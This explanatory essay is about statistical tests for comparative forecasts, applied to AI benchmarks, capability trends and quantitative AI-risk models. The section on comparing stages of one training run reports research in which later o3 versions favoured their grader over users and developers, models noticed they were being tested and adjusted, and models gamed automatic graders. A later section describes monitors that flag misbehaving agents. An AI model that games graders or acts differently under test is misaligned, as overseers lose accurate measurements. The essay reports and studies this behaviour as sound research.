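Siddiqui and Perera compared 12 language models in this way. They first ranked the models by how well they forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres, such as adding staff or introducing an AI voice agent. They then tested whether the models that ranked higher were also better at forecasting the effects of 33 real changes. For comparison, they ranked the models by price and by their position on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, which listed only 11 of the 12. The values of tau in the table assume no ties.

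| Basis for ranking the models | Pairs | Share in the right order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in the simulation | 66 | 89% | 0.78 |
| Price | 66 | 67% | 0.34 |
| LMArena | 55 | 60% | 0.20 |

The simulation ranked the models much better than either simple alternative. The 89% figure is less certain than it looks, because the models' scores on the real changes were close together. A test for any difference between them gave a p-value of 0.07, so differences at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the models were equally good. Part of the agreement may also reflect how well the models estimated their own uncertainty, since both scores penalised ranges that were too narrow or too wide.

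### Eight right out of ten

For direction claims, the usual score is directional accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast and the outcome lie on the same side of the current value. Suppose a forecaster gets eight directions right out of ten. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well with probability

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.055,

because 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences have eight or more correct answers. This looks like fairly good evidence of skill. But if 80% of changes are rises, someone who always says "up" will get at least eight right with probability

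0.302 + 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.68.

The same score is then exactly what we should expect from a rule that uses no information about the individual cases.

Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, found this problem in an AI model adapted to forecast share prices. An early version seemed to predict direction with about 80% accuracy, but on only about 45 test periods. When Cheung recreated the conditions with many more shares, the model was right 62.6% of the time when forecasting about six months (128 trading days) ahead, while always predicting a rise was right 70.4% of the time. Cheung therefore recommends reporting excess accuracy, which is the model's accuracy minus that of the simple rule on the same cases, and was −7.8 percentage points here.

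Using the same cases matters because the share of rises depends on which cases researchers choose. Cheung's data covered companies that were in the stock index at the end of the period, so it left out those that had done badly and dropped out. This made rises more common in the data than they would have been for an investor choosing shares at the time.

In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents' explanations of planned machine-learning experiments help predict the results. In one study, the agents made 111 explicit claims about whether a change would improve a result, and 65 (58.6%) were right. Always predicting improvement would have been right in 64 cases. The agents predicted improvement 109 times, so their one-case advantage came entirely from the other two claims. In another study, forecasts made without the explanations were right 63.2% of the time,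 compared with 62.5% for always predicting a positive change.

When comparing a forecaster with a simple rule, it helps to look only at the cases where exactly one of them is right. McNemar's test checks whether the forecaster is right in more of these cases than chance would explain. At the 128-day horizon, Cheung's main tests had 3 to 20 such cases per test period, too few to support a conclusion about significance. With only three cases, a forecaster with no advantage would be right in all of them one time in eight.

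### Accuracy and information

The Pesaran–Timmermann test, which two economists published in 1992, asks whether a forecaster predicts rises more often when rises actually follow. Let R be the share of outcomes that are rises and F the share of forecasts that are rises. If forecasts and outcomes were unrelated, the expected share of correct forecasts would be

E = RF + (1 − R)(1 − F).

If C is the actual share correct in n cases, the test statistic is

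(C − E) / √(V − W),

where

V = E(1 − E)/n

W = [(2R − 1)²F(1 − F) + (2F − 1)²R(1 − R)]/n + 4RF(1 − R)(1 − F)/n².

V is the variance of the share correct, and W accounts for E being an estimate. In large samples with independent cases, unrelated forecasts would give a value above 1.64 about 5% of the time.

Suppose 80 of 100 changes are rises. Maria predicts 70 rises, of which 66 come true, and 30 falls, of which 16 come true. Tom predicts 55 rises, of which 52 come true, and 45 falls, of which 17 come true.

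| Forecaster | Correct out of 100 | Expected if unrelated | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 80 | 80 | Undefined |
| Maria | 82 | 62 | 5.5 |
| Tom | 69 | 53 | 4.0 |

Maria and Tom both pass the test easily, although Tom is right less often than the rule of always saying "up". Even Maria's lead over that rule is weak evidence. She disagrees with it in 30 cases and is right in 16 of them, and guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 43% of the time.

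Tom's forecasts are still informative. Prices fell after 38% of his predicted falls and 5% of his predicted rises, compared with 20% overall. Someone who would lose a lot from an unexpected fall could use his warnings, while someone who only wants to get the most directions right would do better to ignore them. Reporting both the test and the excess accuracy shows which of these uses the forecasts support. For forecasters who give a probability of a rise, parity calibration checks whether rises happen as often as those probabilities imply.

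Forecasts can also get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. In the simulated call centres, every model's forecasts had the right direction on average for each effect. But the models forecast that an AI voice agent would increase repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, about five times the simulated increase of 0.10. Their forecasts of how much offering callbacks would shorten waiting times were 5.5 to 27 times the simulated reduction. The simulator's effects partly rest on assumptions, so these figures don't show how large the errors would be in a real call centre. A manager who relied on the models could still have chosen a change whose benefit was too small to cover its cost.

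### Why ten pairs are not ten tests

Pairs that share an item are not independent evidence. If city A is wetter than B and B is wetter than C, A must be wetter than C, so getting the third pair right adds no evidence. One misplaced city in the ranking can also make several pairs wrong.

In the rainfall example, the forecast had eight of the ten pairs in the right order. Five cities can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings have at least eight correct pairs, so the chance of doing this well by ranking at random is 14/120, or 0.117. Treating the pairs as separate coin tosses would give 0.055, which is too low because the pairs are not independent.

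The difference grows with the number of items. If the 66 pairs of language models were treated as coin tosses, the chance of scoring at least 89% would be about one in 80 billion. Siddiqui and Perera instead shuffled the 12 models' scores on the real changes 10,000 times and measured how often the rankings agreed as closely as the real ones did. This gave a probability of 0.0002, which is still strong evidence but much weaker than the coin-toss figure suggests.

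Direction claims can depend on one another too. If a forecaster predicts each month whether prices will be higher in a year, consecutive forecasts cover 11 of the same months. Hundreds of shares may also rise together because the whole market rises. *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) uses a version of the Pesaran–Timmermann test that pools many series. It also suggests adjusting another test of forecast accuracy when forecasts are for more than one period ahead, because their errors may be correlated.

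A forecaster can exploit the dependence between questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 who answers a set of questions about American politics in 2025 and gives each presidential candidate an even chance of winning. If the forecaster picks one candidate and bases every answer on that candidate's victory, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score, so fifty correct directions would be little more evidence of skill than one correct guess.

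One remedy is to remove each group of related cases in turn and check whether the result still holds. The 33 organisational changes came from four sources. When Siddiqui and Perera left out the two changes at an American bank, the rank correlation between the simulated and real results fell from 0.92 to 0.73. The rankings still agreed fairly well, but the two bank changes had contributed much more than their share to the agreement.

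### Writing the claim down first

A comparative claim can be hard to check if it is loosely worded. "Storms will do more damage than wildfires" could refer to insured losses or all losses, over one year or ten, and it doesn't specify how to count damage from a fire that a storm started. The outcome of a direction claim may depend on whether the judge uses the first published figure or a later revision. A claim that something will double needs a range, since hardly anything doubles exactly. Forecasters should settle these points in advance, along with the data source, the simple rule the forecast will be compared with, and what to do about ties or missing outcomes.

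The wording of a forecast matters especially when events are rare. Suppose the town's engineers are exactly right about the average damage, and failures occur independently at random. Over ten years, there is a 49% chance that storms do more damage, a 24% chance that wildfires do more, and a 27% chance that neither does any. A decade in which wildfires do more damage is therefore only weak evidence against the engineers. Testing the claim that storms are worse on average takes many similar towns or a very long record.

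Fixing the rules in advance also stops forecasters from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards. In a study of 111 direction claims, Ning and colleagues compared forecasts made with an agent's explanation of the planned experiment against forecasts made with no explanation or with one of a different experiment. Of the five comparisons in their main table, one clearly favoured the matching explanation, two clearly went against it and two were unclear. Without a fixed rule, they could have reported only the favourable one. The researchers had set their decision rule before seeing the outcomes, and under that rule the result was inconclusive.

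When plans change, researchers can disclose it. On 29 October 2026, before running the simulation, Siddiqui and Perera set five criteria for agreement between their rankings, and the results met all five. They settled the final list of 33 real changes on 2 November, when they already had the simulation results, and they label the comparison with LMArena as added after the fact. Their original plan allowed that comparison only if the leaderboard listed every model.

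## Applying the tests to AI capability and behaviour indicators

Researchers can check comparative claims about AI unusually often, because new models and new tests appear every few weeks. So far, two models have tended to keep the same order across tests only when the gap between them is wide. Recent forecasters were right that AI would improve but underestimated how much the pace would increase. The apparent size of an improvement depends so much on the measure that the same two models can look almost equal or 90 times apart.

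### How the indicators work

An indicator is a measured quantity that people take as a sign of risk. For AI capability, the simplest indicator is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. One such benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest problems in early 2026, and its later model Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that a model it released in September 2026 scored 98%.

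At that point the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Researchers then write a harder test, which starts a new regime. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can draw one trend line through the scores on both tests. 40% on the new test might be a better result than 95% on the old one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by putting all tasks on one scale, the time they take a human expert. It combined tasks that take a programmer a few seconds with research problems designed for a full day's work. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours.

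*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and success falls with task length as in the example above. A model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 67% of these 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would complete 80%. With only ten such tasks, the difference would be about one task, which could easily be due to luck.

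Epoch AI's solution is to combine many tests into a single number. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses a method that Ho and colleagues developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), based on the statistics of school exams. In its usual form, the method assumes that

log-odds of success = a × (C − D),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 for two tests, and one model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its log-odds are 2 and −2, so the hard test is 4 units more difficult. If a second model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability is 2 units higher than the first model's, and the formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy test.

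Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all these predictions unchanged, so the index has no natural zero and ratios of its values are meaningless. Epoch AI chose 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for one version of GPT-5. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 11% above GPT-5. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same two models would have been at 66, or 32% above GPT-5.

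Even the gaps between index values depend on the assumed formula. Anyone could stretch the top of the scale, change the formula to match, and fit the same scores equally well. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, capability has only what Stevens called an ordinal scale.

Saturation is also a problem for the index, because the log-odds of a 100% score are infinite and the researchers have to replace the score with a slightly lower one. Using 99% gives odds of 99 to 1, while 99.9% gives odds of 999 to 1, about ten times higher, although the model's answers are the same. Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method for the index in November 2026. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) published *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. By then, GPT-6 Astra had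 scored 100% on one hacking test.

### Close rivals change places

Agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools over many steps, can rank quite differently on different benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks put about 61% of pairs of agents in the same order when their correlation is 0.32 and about 83% when it is 0.85, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

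Patel and colleagues also describe a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked the teams on public tasks and then on hidden ones. In the planning part, the two rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69. In the execution part, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. With so few teams, the two execution rankings could be moderately similar, unrelated or partly reversed, but they are unlikely to be nearly the same. The 20 planning teams also had only eight different public scores, which left many pairs tied, with no order to test.

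A developer can check for this problem before deploying an agent. Patel and colleagues suggest ranking agents on all but one part of a benchmark, then testing whether the order holds on the part left out. For example, the agents that are best at diagnosing faults in chillers may not be best at diagnosing them in hydraulic pumps. The easiest version of the check splits the tasks at random. Patel and colleagues consider failing this version strong evidence against the ranking, but they don't think passing it is informative.

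The leading general-purpose models are now so close that their order depends on who measures them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1. Another testing group, Artificial Analysis, put Astra five points below Fable on its own index, according to R&D World. In Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, Astra led on five of the nine tests and Fable on four.

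Models that tie on an index can also differ widely in practice. Epoch AI gave several models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors, which roughly tied at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

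The index had the two models tied, so there was no ordering for this result to refute. But a company that took the tie to mean the models were equally useful would have been wrong, at least for work like Epoch AI's. The size of the gap is uncertain because the October test had only 11 tasks. Two tasks that Fable completed perfectly and Astra failed completely would produce an 18-point gap.

OpenAI's own figures reverse the order for professional work. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, so the comparison was not quite even. Results also depend on how much computation each model may use. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial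 Analysis index at its highest setting but only tied for the lead one setting lower.

Wider gaps have been more reliable. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Remote Labor Index scores for two models that had also been tested on FrontierMath.

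| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest problems | 88% | 75% | 13 points | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | 6.3% | 9.5 points | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The order is the same on two very different kinds of work, but predicting from the ratio of the mathematics scores would have greatly underestimated how many times more projects Fable would complete. The odds ratio changed much less. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, it stays about the same when two tests separate models about equally sharply. But this is only one pair of models, and a constant odds ratio could not explain the pairs whose order reverses between tests.

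Errors in a test do little harm to a ranking if they affect all models similarly. Epoch AI found and corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly similar.

The published uncertainty can show in advance which index rankings to doubt. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, an index value of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval is as wide as six months of progress. Two models released a month apart will often have overlapping intervals. Their order may still be fairly certain if they took the same tests, because their scores then share some of the error. A better check is to estimate the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. *Updating the ECI methodology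 to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the new version of the index makes this possible.

### Rising, and rising faster

A forecast that the best AI score on a test will rise is rarely wrong. The best score so far can never fall, and until the test saturates, someone usually beats it within months. Forecasters therefore deserve little credit for predicting a rise, just as they deserve little for always predicting economic growth, which is also usually right.

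It is harder to predict whether a company's next model will do better than its last one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but the two scored the same on Epoch AI's work tasks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new models did slightly worse on some biology tests. A claim that the new version would be "better" is therefore right, wrong or undecided, depending on the test.

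Forecasters can also predict whether progress will speed up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted different curves to the history of four indicators and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four gave strong evidence of acceleration. The researchers attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

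METR later looked for acceleration inside Anthropic, which gave it access to results for unreleased models. According to its report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

A single jump in scores with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate, could also explain the results for public models alone. The internal models' scores do not fit that explanation, but outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasters of British inflation faced a similar question in 2021, when they had to decide whether a few high values were a single jump or a new trend.

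Before these results, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Over 12 months, that would give 14 to 16 months of progress at the old rate, whereas METR's estimate gives 23. Greenblatt was right that progress would speed up but underestimated how much. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

If Greenblatt meant only the speed-up caused by AI doing research, the comparison with his forecast is inexact, because METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration but not all of it. If AI caused half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.45, which is still above his range. But if the true total is 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval, half of the increase gives 1.25, which is within his range. The evidence that his forecast was too low is therefore good but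 not conclusive.

### How many times better

Forecasters often summarise AI progress by how many months the time horizon takes to double. This claim about relative size is much more reliable over years than over months. The table uses METR's estimates for two earlier models and three possible values for Opus 4.6, and does not account for the uncertainty in the earlier estimates.

| Period | Doubling time if Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours | 12 hours | 66 hours |
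|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) | 5.6 months | 4.7 months | 3.5 months |
| From GPT-5 (3 hours, August 2025) | 8.1 months | 3.0 months | 1.3 months |

Over three years, the growth is so large that even a big error in the last value changes the doubling time by only a few weeks or about a month. Over six months, the same error can put the doubling time anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. Extrapolations depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers a horizon that starts at 87 hours and doubles every month for seven months. It would reach 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which the article considers unlikely. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would reach about 240 hours.

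The doubling time is the same on two tests if the ratio between a model's horizons on them is the same for every model. Suppose real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and every model's horizon on real jobs is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. Both horizons then have the same doubling time. But if the ratio was a tenth for GPT-4 and a fortieth for Opus 4.6, the horizon on real jobs doubled two fewer times between those models, and its doubling time was 6.4 months instead of 4.7. To check whether the ratio changed, researchers would need to measure old and new models on the same real jobs.

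Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The direction is the same on both measures, since both show acceleration, but the size and date of the acceleration depend on which measure is used.

Log-perplexity, a measure proposed by OpenAI, gives a picture that differs even more. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it gets further training for particular tasks. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a factor of about 90. The two measures are compatible because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from reasoning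 models, which log-perplexity leaves out. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, log-perplexity improved a great deal.

The amount of computation used in training is also an incomplete measure of AI progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Forecasters who say that "AI will double" therefore have to name the measure, and they should check the claim on a second one before applying it to anything people care about, such as how much work AI can do.

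A percentage score has the same problem for a single task. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements does not put a model 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. All the work they describe would have had to be revised or rejected. An increase from 65% to 82% could save an editor some time without letting the company hand over any task, while a smaller increase that brings one task up to the full standard could save more.

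### Comparing stages of one training run

Researchers also make comparative claims about how AI models behave. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model could learn to give whatever answers the grader scores highly, even when its users or developers want something else.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

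This ordering is much more reliable than any estimate of how often such a model would put a grader first in everyday use. Real users rarely tell a model that its grader disagrees with them, so the test produces the behaviour far more often than normal use would. If the true rates in use were 1% for an early version and 3% for a late one, and the test multiplied the odds of both by 42, the measured rates would be 30% and 57%. Both would be far too high, and their ratio would be about two instead of three, but the order would be right.

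The versions plausibly share the same error because they had the same design, came from the same training run and were tested on the same kind of conflict. They differed mainly in how much training they had. Comparing o3 with another company's model would be less reliable, since the two might interpret the instructions differently or have learned different habits from their data.

Some errors could still affect late versions more than early ones. A late version might learn the taught beliefs more thoroughly, or detect more often that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour to suit a grader. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of noticing tests than its predecessor, so this tendency can differ between models. Researchers can partly check for both problems by measuring how well each version has learned the beliefs and how often it mentions being tested. If the versions differ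 little on both measures, the ordering is more trustworthy.

The result also creates a problem for capability rankings, because a model that is better than its rivals at producing work that automatic graders rate highly will score too high wherever software does the grading. Since the error is specific to that model, it can reverse the order. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is an impression and not a measurement. Automatic graders can also be less consistent with experts than experts are with each other. In one study of industrial agents that Patel and colleagues describe, AI graders had an agreement score of 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts grading the same work.

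### Forecasting rare failures

Even with a very large record, an estimate of how often a model will misbehave in use depends on what is counted. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that real-time monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents working inside Anthropic. A separate system that reviews some of the records afterwards flags one or two cases per 1,000, a rate about 50 to 90 times higher. Neither is the true rate of misbehaviour, since a monitor can miss bad decisions and flag harmless ones. Comparing this month's rate with last month's on the same monitor would be safer, provided that the agents' work and the monitor's settings have not changed.

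The hardest failures to forecast are those too rare to appear in any test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably not trigger it, but ten billion prompts in real use would trigger it about a hundred times.

Schwarzer and Niekum study a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues developed in 2025. Researchers give every test prompt a risk score, which measures how close the model came to failing, then extrapolate from the highest scores. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in ten scores above 2, one in 100 scores above 4 and one in 1,000 scores above 6. The score rises by 2 each time the prompts become ten times rarer, so the method forecasts that one prompt in a million will score above 12.

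This assumes that the scores keep rising along the same line and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst scores in use. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is an unusual kind that scores about 20. The test has a 1% chance of including one, but a million prompts in use would contain about ten. The highest score would then be about 20 instead of 12.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts that had been labelled toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 language models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the results for another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

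Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis gives a reason to doubt that the method ranks models correctly by their worst failures, even though all 11 errors had the same sign. Part of the error is random noise that follows the same pattern for every model, apart from its scale. The rest depends on how each model's risk scores behave at the extreme, so it may not cancel when models are compared. In the example above, a second model with a forecast of 13 and no hidden weakness would look riskier than the first but would be safer, and results on common prompts could not reveal the mistake.

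Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasts from the small set to the large one. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error almost eight times smaller. The model's worst failures also became less severe. But the training can make failures predictable only on the kinds of prompt that the researchers have collected, or on prompts similar enough for the training to generalise to them.

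## Applying the tests to AI harm indicators and risk models

A capability score doesn't show how much harm people will do with an AI model. A model that can write malware does no damage if criminals don't use it, or if their targets have good defences. Researchers have begun to build risk models that estimate each step from capability to harm and multiply the estimates together. The results are usually in dollars of damage a year, so they look like level forecasts. Some of the comparisons behind these totals are easier to defend than the totals, but others can be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

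### From a test score to a sum of money

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes six steps. Researchers first choose scenarios, such as a gang attacking small businesses with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. They then split each scenario into factors and estimate each factor for a world without AI. Next they choose an indicator for each factor, usually a benchmark. They ask experts what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, they run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

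Suppose the experts give these estimates for one scenario:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Damage a year | $10 million | $48 million | 4.8 |

The two totals are level forecasts, as is any statement such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $100 million in damage". The uplift of 4.8 is a relative-size claim. Saying that AI increases the number of attempts is a direction claim, and saying that it helps more with success than with the number of attempts is an ordering claim.

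The estimated uplift can be right even when both totals are wrong. If there are actually 60 gangs without AI, and AI increases their number by half, the true totals are $30 million and $144 million, but the ratio is still 4.8. If AI instead adds ten gangs however many there were before, the true ratio is 3.7. We can't tell from the baseline data whether AI increases the number of gangs by half or by ten.

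Errors in the uplift estimates themselves do not cancel. The ransomware model that human experts worked on had ten factors. An expert who overestimates AI's effect on each of them by 20% makes the overall ratio about six times too high. Splitting a question into parts averages out only unrelated errors, and an expert who is too impressed by AI may overestimate all ten effects. The simulation partly allows for this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, but it can't remove a bias that every expert shares.

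The method also leaves out some links between factors. If attacks succeeded more often, more gangs would probably join in, which would make the true total higher than the model's. Defenders would probably spend more if their losses rose, and this would make the true total lower than the model's.

### What the experts agreed on

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried out the elicitation on a single factor. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware without AI, then asked for the chance with AI models of increasing ability, as measured by Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The experts estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

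The experts' estimates varied widely, but the averages rose with the difficulty of the puzzles. That rise is weak evidence because it was almost inevitable given the question. A model that can solve both easy and hard puzzles can hardly be less useful to an attacker than one that can solve only the easy ones.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then applied the full method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine human experts estimated the factors for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For all nine scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different security professionals.

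In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for total uplift could differ by more than a factor of ten. Both groups forecast an increase, but they disagreed about its size. Their agreement on direction is weak evidence, because the language model has presumably learned from what human experts write.

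Some of the simulated estimates also contradicted one another. For certain factors, the simulated experts estimated less uplift when the AI model could solve a harder task. They had been told that the model could also solve all the easier tasks, so at least one estimate in each pair must be wrong. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have given more weight to a task's relevance to the attack than to its difficulty, or that the difficulty ranking was wrong. The human experts made fewer such errors, but they saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers. One of them gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

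In two of the nine scenarios, the models implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the total risk. The simulated experts gave a reason for this, which was that unreliable tools could mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with an average of

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attacks a year, with a range from 0 to 100. The average is 23.3. A simulated expert then guesses 12 attacks with AI, with a range from 8 to 16, which gives an average of 12. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by almost half because the second range has no long upper tail. A forecaster can catch this error by checking whether the best guesses and the averages move in the same direction. Having the same people estimate both ranges would also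 help.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and describe the results as illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Good predictions of test scores

Simulated experts can be tested on questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave a panel of simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked the panel to predict the hidden one. They repeated this for every score on three benchmarks. For the two leading models they used as experts, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

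These results are good, but they show calibration only for benchmark scores. The panels could see many outcomes from the same regime, and most of their skill came from knowing which agents they were judging. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two benchmarks fell below zero. Nobody can give a panel a similar list of AI models and the damage criminals did with each, so a panel estimating damage lacks the information that made the score predictions accurate.

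The panels also did worse when they had to extrapolate. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen. The panels' ranges of plausible scores contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so the top of such a range is not a reliable upper bound on risk.

Lorenz and Fritz found a similar pattern when they repeated human expert studies with simulated panels. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human ones near known baselines and further away on long extrapolations and open-ended counts. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. Lorenz and Fritz accept that the quantities they ultimately want to estimate have no observable true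 values, and that their tests can provide only partial validation.

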